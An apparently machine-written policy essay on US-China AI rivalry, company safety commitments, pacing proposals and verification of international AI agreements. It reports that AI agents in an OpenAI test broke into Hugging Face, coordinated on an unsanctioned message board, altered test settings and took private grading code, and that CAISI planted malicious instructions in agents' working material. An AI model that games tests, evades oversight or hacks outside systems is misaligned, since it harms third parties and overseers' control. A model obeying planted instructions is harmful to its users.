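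Anthropic's promise to wait depends on its lead over every competitor. OpenAI was finishing a similar model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so even a two-year American lead over China would not have required Anthropic to wait.

These policies are strong evidence that competition between developers weakens safety commitments, because the companies give it as a reason. A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise might blame its competitors anyway, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both include conditions that depend on competitors' behaviour. The policies are much weaker evidence about China. Williams and Freund mostly accept Anthropic's reasoning but worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth", sometimes lacking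 numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had undergone six months of tests before its release in 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that, according to sources, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with its American rivals Meta, Google and xAI.

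OpenAI's framework, published four days after the report, relies on automated tests so that the company can release models more often. A shorter test can still be good if it is automated, but people involved in the testing said that it had become less thorough, and outside testers were still complaining in 2026. Some told Axios that they now got days with a model instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that they often had to share one access point with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed much of this on a system in which companies give access voluntarily and testers have "to stay on their good side".

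The week before that article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI's framework requires protection against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour when the company widely uses a model rated High for hacking in its own work. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had put that protection in place properly, and that others had made a similar allegation in February. If they are right, OpenAI fell short of its promises without relying on its clause about competitors.

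There is moderately good evidence that companies have cut testing time. Several people reported it independently, more than a year apart, but nobody has published a systematic record of testing times across companies. They attribute the cuts to the race to market, and none of them describes a company shortening a test because of a Chinese model.

### Chinese laboratories

Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Some AI companies signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. DeepSeek also did not join a second round of domestic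 safety pledges. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a plan for reducing risks and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. It also planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to obey these instructions than agents based on American frontier models, and in simulations they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The US government has an interest in making Chinese models look dangerous, but DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so others can repeat the tests.

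R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and the newer evidence is mixed. An independent assessment published in April 2026, which Anthropic cites, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models. A Chinese state-affiliated think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. Concordia AI, which also runs its own tests of frontier models, reported in the newsletter in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating.

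Rivalry with the United States may explain some of this. Several people told the Asia Society at China's main AI conference in July that American chip controls can harm safety by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. This is the most direct claim that competition between the two states has weakened company safety, but it came from people who want the controls lifted. Chips are scarce in China, but teaching a model to refuse plainly malicious requests takes little compute compared with training it, so the shortage probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 94% and 8%.

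China's own rules offer a better explanation. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of legal compliance, and that regulators care mainly about politically sensitive content. The law requires much less on catastrophic risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance, said in an interview that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government", as quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

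The evidence is fairly strong that leading Chinese models had weaker safeguards than American ones, at least until spring 2026, but weak that the race caused this. The race may have made the problem harder to fix. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

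### China as a reason for fewer rules

American politicians often cite China when they oppose AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by imposing "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission. Some were in its argument for weaker copyright limits on training data, though OpenAI would have wanted cheap training data whatever China did.

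The timing of one well-known rollback of AI rules suggests that competition with China was not the main reason for it. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had hampered American companies without regard for whether China would do the same to its own. But Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The platform gave no reason involving China.

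People making this argument have also lost important votes in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Congress also declined to put federal pre-emption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and describing the country as in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI.

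In 2024, opponents of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 warned that it would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main objection was that it regulated models by their cost and size instead of by the risks of how people used them. He gave no reason involving China in his veto message.

People who believe in the rivalry also disagree about regulation, so fear of China alone does not determine their views. Anthropic wants a long American lead, yet it opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws and supported a later California safety law. Meta funded a group whose advertisements used China to argue against state laws. Anthropic may have expected the rules to burden it less, since it already published a safety framework.

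China's influence on Trump's position in September 2026 is easier to see because he gave China as his reason. He resisted calls to slow AI development because he believed slowing down would help China catch up, Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The argument also applies more directly to the speed of development than to, say, a state law on chatbots.

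Even so, by May 2026 the same administration had approved exporting more AI computing power to companies with Chinese ties than Huawei would make all year. It probably would not have done that if its main fear were that China would catch up. Officials who define winning as selling American technology everywhere could consistently oppose both a slowdown and strict chip controls, but they couldn't also cite the danger of Chinese companies getting close to the frontier to support their position.

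Very strong evidence shows that American officials and companies use China as an argument against regulation. The evidence that this argument changed the outcome is moderate for Trump's refusal to slow development and weak for the repeal of Biden's order. The votes in Congress show that politicians can share the fear of China and still reject the argument against regulation.

### Mutually assured deregulation

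Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri says the argument for it depends on three premises: that moving faster produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that the lead makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three and concludes that if each country removes its rules to get ahead, all will become more vulnerable.

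Abiri argues that countries shouldn't give up permanent protections for a temporary gain, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months as evidence that a lead won't last. That evidence is not conclusive, because test scores can converge while one country still reaches each level months before the other. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the start of 2026. That lead is real but short, so Abiri's argument partly holds.

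Abiri's evidence about the cost of regulation comes mostly from environmental policy. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Both the costs and the benefits of regulation depend on the rule. AI companies might cope with clear rules about liability or disclosure as well as other companies have coped with environmental rules, but a rule that delayed every new model by three months could use up a third to a half of a lead of six to nine months.

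The third part of the thesis is about security. In the near term, Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. In the medium term, it would remove checks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, that help keep biological weapons from small groups. In the long term, it would encourage countries to deploy AGI they can't control. The argument about biological weapons is the most persuasive, because such weapons would hurt the country that removed its rules even if it won the race.

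The "mutual" part of the thesis has less support. Abiri's main Chinese example is a set of rules for generative AI that Beijing softened in July 2023. The final version dropped a plan to license every service before launch and an accuracy requirement that companies could not realistically meet. But Washington was moving towards regulation then, and Biden signed his safety order three months later, so Beijing was not responding to American deregulation. China may well have softened the rules to help its companies compete, as the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang also argues. Abiri acknowledges that because Beijing's deliberations are secret, scholars have to infer its motives from public statements and successive drafts.

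### Rules that came anyway

China kept most of those rules. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must still file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values", and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. China regulates its AI industry more strictly than the United States does in some ways, yet it has stayed within months of the frontier. American opponents of regulation can reply that these rules restrict models' output, not the pace of development. China has been slower to make rules about extreme risks. Its revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

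California passed an AI safety law, SB 53, a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer, so some of the strongest models may not count as frontier models. SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, as long as the company follows the framework it published for managing risks.

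The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, by up to sixteen months, because it wanted to reduce the burden on European companies and the technical standards they needed were late. European officials worry about falling behind America and China, so competition between countries probably played a part. But the proposal would only postpone those rules, and it left frontier developers' duties mostly unchanged.

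These laws have changed what companies do. OpenAI (2026) published a new governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the European code. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies, including Meta and xAI, published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is fairly strong evidence that governments can improve company safety during a race, at least on disclosure. The laws also achieved more than companies did by waiting for one another to act.

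The Trump administration has moved towards more oversight while arguing against a slowdown. In June 2026 an executive order began to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, although Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". The reason for this oversight was national security, which had elsewhere been used to argue against it.

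On September 29 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors before they know exactly what those standards will require. The accord shows that a government committed to winning the race can still ask for precautions. Whether it makes AI safer will depend on the standards and on what happens to a company that fails an audit.

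### Missiles and nuclear tests

The Cold War provides clearer examples of how rivalry between states affects policy. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the "missile gap", the false belief, encouraged by Khrushchev's exaggerations, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. American intelligence learned the truth in 1961, but the Kennedy administration still planned a large force, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, reportedly told Kennedy that this was the smallest number Congress would accept. The Air Force, contractors and many politicians had come to support a buildup because they feared falling behind, and they continued to support it after the intelligence changed. Better evidence about China's AI plans might similarly have little effect on American policy.

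Nuclear testing shows more directly how a rival's actions can end a precaution. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961. Kennedy ordered new American tests four days later, and the first took place on September 15. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. No decision about AI safety has yet followed a Chinese action so quickly or so clearly.

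Nuclear testing also harmed the people it was supposed to protect. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from the Nevada test site, mostly from the 1950s, would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer in the United States, with a range of roughly 11,000 to 212,000. The government accepted a danger to its citizens for the sake of the race, and officials dishonestly assured people living nearby that the tests were safe.

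Yet in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the same three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, and the United States carried out about two-thirds of its tests after the treaty. The ban greatly reduced fallout without requiring anyone to stop developing weapons. AI rules have followed a similar pattern so far. Governments have managed to require disclosure, which barely slows a developer. Anthropic, meanwhile, has dropped a promise that might have forced it to stop.

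## Whether rivals can agree to limits

Many people who want the United States to lead in AI and many who oppose the race want an agreement with China to limit the dangers, but they disagree about what should come first. Dario Amodei and others think democracies should first secure a large lead, because a rival that is behind has more reason to bargain and a leader has time to spend on safety. Their critics think pursuing such a lead pushes the rival to race harder and destroys the trust an agreement needs.

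The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute in 1946, when only the Americans had nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs once an international inspection system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Even with a monopoly, the United States couldn't get an agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. But they had agreed on the 1963 test ban while the United States was well ahead, so a lead evidently doesn't rule out an agreement.

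### The case for cooperating instead of racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a detailed case for cooperation. They define racing as making frontier AI policy mainly to get AGI before anyone else, and argue that it harms the country that does it, even if that country cares only about its own interests. They grant, for the sake of argument, that AGI could come soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, and that a rival is also pursuing it.

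They list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- The people who control AGI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A state that is falling behind starts a preventive war.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- Competition leads people to hand over power to AI gradually, even though each system does what its owner wants.

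Teaching AI systems to do what their developers intend would directly address only the first danger. The five dangers also rest on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the others. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. If racing doubled each chance to 10%, the chance of at least one would be about 41%, and eliminating the first danger would only lower that to about 34%.

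Several of these dangers call for laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time and public debate. A race leaves less time and encourages secrecy. It also makes safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous system helps only if the developer can then stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. That is true even if researchers need advanced systems to study, as advocates of racing say.

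They then question how much a country would gain by leading. A slightly better AI might not give it a decisive advantage over a country with the previous version. The leader might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. An intelligence explosion could produce a gap that large, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage.

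The paper shows how these arguments change the payoffs for one country:

| | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last step matters more than the paper suggests. With the payoffs in the third row, a country still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Only raising the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5 gives it a reason to hold back, because this turns the game into a stag hunt. Holding back is then better if the country thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold is only illustrative, since the numbers are only meant to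 show which outcomes are better. The case against racing therefore depends a good deal on how well cooperation would work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think rivals could cooperate. Cold War rivals did. In 2025, governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many strong models were open-weight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect none of this in a real race. Racing may also provoke a rival to race, whereas holding back makes it less afraid. If racing is dangerous even for the winner, both sides have a selfish reason to avoid it. They could start by working together on safety techniques or on preventing misuse, which doesn't require a treaty limiting AI.

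The paper does not assess how likely governments are to cooperate on the scale required. It also has little on enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions, which might not deter a government that expected to dominate the world. It takes no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. It calls that case unrealistic, but many American officials believe they are in it. Some of the evidence that there was no race has weakened since 2025, because Chinese developers have begun keeping their best models private and Beijing has proposed its own controls on AI exports.

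### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 did more than the theoretical arguments to make a slowdown a political issue. During an OpenAI test of AI agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

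In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers. It said the agents changed a test's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's account suggests the agents had a much narrower motive than conquest. But they attacked an outside company in pursuit of it, so a swarm could do great harm without seeking conquest.

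The incident also matters for relations between states. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have had to decide whether the break-in was an accident or a deliberate American attack.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei's other reason for writing the essay was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argues, they are full of useful lessons, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His proposal for *pacing* AI wouldn't halt development. It has three steps:

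1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, since some of this coordination would be legally difficult.
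3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei says the steps don't have to come strictly in that order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes the third step as talks with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That limits what the United States could offer. More access to chips is one of the things China most obviously wants, and without offering it, the United States would need to offer something else, such as a slowdown of its own, safety research or a share of AI's benefits.

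The November essay proposes five principles for laws covering companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, and a second post, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), summarise them:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess each frontier model when it starts training or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
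- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block both releases and training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside companies, as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** An agency would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

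For the last principle, Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit but can still use the new model for safety work during that time. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments. The company lost time and some income as a result, though its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, Parekh reports.

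If each wait set American developers back by the full 90 days and China didn't slow down, an American lead of six to nine months would be gone after two or three new models. The actual setback would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

It might be lower still if China depends on American progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American restraint would slow Chinese developers too, since they would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. An earlier plan by Lifland and colleagues put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but they now think it may be better to start at home and expand from there. This offers a way to resolve the dispute over which should come first, but how well it works depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying,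 which nobody has measured well.

### Too slow, too fast or too friendly to Anthropic

Some critics think pacing is much too weak. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for an international halt. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, slowing down a little may only postpone the disaster. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes companies can build it safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The dispute is mostly about how hard the control problem is,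 and partly about whether China would join a halt.

Others want no slowdown at all. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX quickly endorsed the September essay, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called it a hoax. President Trump said at the Shenzhen summit in November that he opposed strong regulation that would suppress AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On this view, by slowing down, the United States would give up part of its lead to guard against a danger that may not be real.

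In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company could drop any part that hindered it. He doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. If Anthropic's funders pay them well, they have a reason to please the company, and if they earn a fifth of what its engineers do, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors can resist such pressure because the law places them inside the bank and backs them with the threat of fines.

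The November plan partly answers Karpf, since it calls for legal requirements and an agency that can stop a training run. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called in an essay for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September, but they named no role for government and no means of enforcement, Parekh notes. Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators remains open. It would matter even more in an agreement with China, because Beijing would have to trust people inside American companies and Washington would have to trust their Chinese counterparts.

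### Checking that a rival keeps its word

Governments rarely rely on a rival's promise alone for their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish *verification*, which gives each side information about whether the other is complying, from *enforcement*, which penalizes cheating. Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), group ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellites, intelligence on shipments and whistleblowers require little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Inspectors need its permission, and some checks need specially designed chips.

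#### Counting chips

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare the factories' output with each country's declared stock to detect large diversions of new chips. They would have much more trouble tracing chips that were bought before the counting began or smuggled.

Smugglers may have brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If each were as powerful as an H100 and ran at 40% of its rated speed, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, and just 10,000 of them could do it in about ten months. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A count that missed 10,000 chips could therefore miss the training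 of a very capable model.

Chips could also report roughly where they are. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. This could expose a chip that someone had moved to another continent, but not one that its owner had disconnected. It would also require each side to accept a reporting device in its most important computers. Beijing would probably be suspicious of such a device, since China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied.

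#### Inspecting data centres

Satellites can find the largest data centres but can measure their capacity only roughly, as at Horinger. Inspectors inside could count the chips and check whether fast connections link enough of them for a large training run.

Inspectors would also have to find the sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling, which is about a twentieth of what Horinger's equipment can draw, and it could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. Inspectors visiting a known data centre could see what its computers are capable of but might not be able to tell what they are being used for, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a model at night.

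#### Checking training runs

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a full history of every large run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, match their records to the declared runs, and repeat short pieces of the training to check the results.

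Random checks can work with a small sample. If an illegal training run used 1% of a country's chips, and the records of any one of them would expose it, inspecting 300 chips would catch it about 95% of the time. The required number depends on the share of chips involved, so a country with a million chips wouldn't need many more checks than one with 100,000. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. They might also struggle to detect newer training methods, in which a model spends much of its time generating answers and then learns from the best ones, because this looks much like serving customers from the outside.

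#### Protecting secrets

A full training history would be extremely valuable to a competitor, which *Against racing to AGI* calls a central obstacle to verification. Any inspector who can see how a model works may be able to help copy it.

Developers could give inspectors a *cryptographic hash* of each record, a short digital fingerprint that reveals almost nothing about its contents. If inspectors later examined the record, they could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. They could examine it on a computer that both sides had checked and that revealed only whether the run followed the rules. But a hash can't show that the original record was complete, and both sides would have to trust the computer. Nuclear powers have studied similar devices since the 1990s to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design, but no treaty yet relies on them to count warheads.

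#### Progress that needs little compute

All these methods work best against large projects, but large projects may become less necessary. If better training techniques cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. A limit based on compute would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

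Yudkowsky and Soares would set a very low threshold for international monitoring, covering anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Eight of these chips (H100s) would need about a thousand years to train a model using 10^26 operations. But if the compute needed fell to a third each year, after six years the same chips could train an equally capable model in under a year and a half. That helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into more efficient methods. Such research would be even harder to monitor, since it can start with a few people and a small experiment.

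Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope that frontier AI will continue to need large, visible clusters. But they also think deterrence by sabotage can only be temporary, because they expect large data centres to become unnecessary eventually. If they do, verification based on chips and data centres will also be temporary.

Amodei's preference for capability thresholds has a related drawback. A threshold keeps its meaning as methods improve, so it makes a better domestic law than a limit on compute. But inspectors can't measure a capability from satellite images or chip counts. They have to test the model, and a government could hide its best one. Verifying a ban on fully automated AI research would require inspectors inside the laboratories who understood the work, the people a rival would least want to admit.

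Two governments could probably verify limits on very large data centres and training runs with existing technology and a good deal of access, but they couldn't yet reliably verify limits on small projects or on what a secret model can do. Limits on large data centres and training runs would be most useful if the governments agreed on them soon, while leading models still need many chips.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

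The United States and China have so far agreed only on things that require no inspections. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not have the force of a treaty. It probably required no concession from either side, since neither had announced plans to let a machine make that decision.

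Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, and that chip controls were not part of the talks. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during that round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

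Trump and Xi then met in Washington, where they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same. The Chinese one uses the term "AI", while the American one uses "super intelligence", which the White House said both sides had agreed to use. They also differ on whether the next exchange would take place "by" November (the American wording) or "in" November. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports.

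An incident channel could be very useful after an accident like the one at Hugging Face, because a government could quickly say that it hadn't ordered an attack. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

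US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November 10 speech that the US-China dialogue on AI was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

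On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the value of some minimum safeguards but hadn't discussed what those would be. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved.

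In a television interview the next day, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Either version covers far more than the nuclear statement of 2024. The first would affect drones that choose their own targets, while the second might not. Neither would be easy to verify, since an army could remove the human from a weapon's controls with a software update.

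By early December, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle about military AI. The dialogue had met at least once, in September, but there were no prominent reports of a separate session in November or of a working channel. Ten weeks had passed since the September summit. The hotline between Washington and Moscow went into service in August 1963, about ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a detailed agreement on its equipment and routes. Even when a channel works, one side may refuse to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

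The talks offer only limited support for the idea that a lead makes a rival negotiate. China was behind and did join the talks, and the new chip controls didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting. But in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position was easy to take because the country that is ahead would lose more from a joint slowdown, and nobody has tested whether he would accept inspections. Trump had said in September that his wish to keep the U.S. lead, which was supposed to make an agreement possible, made him reluctant to add safeguards.
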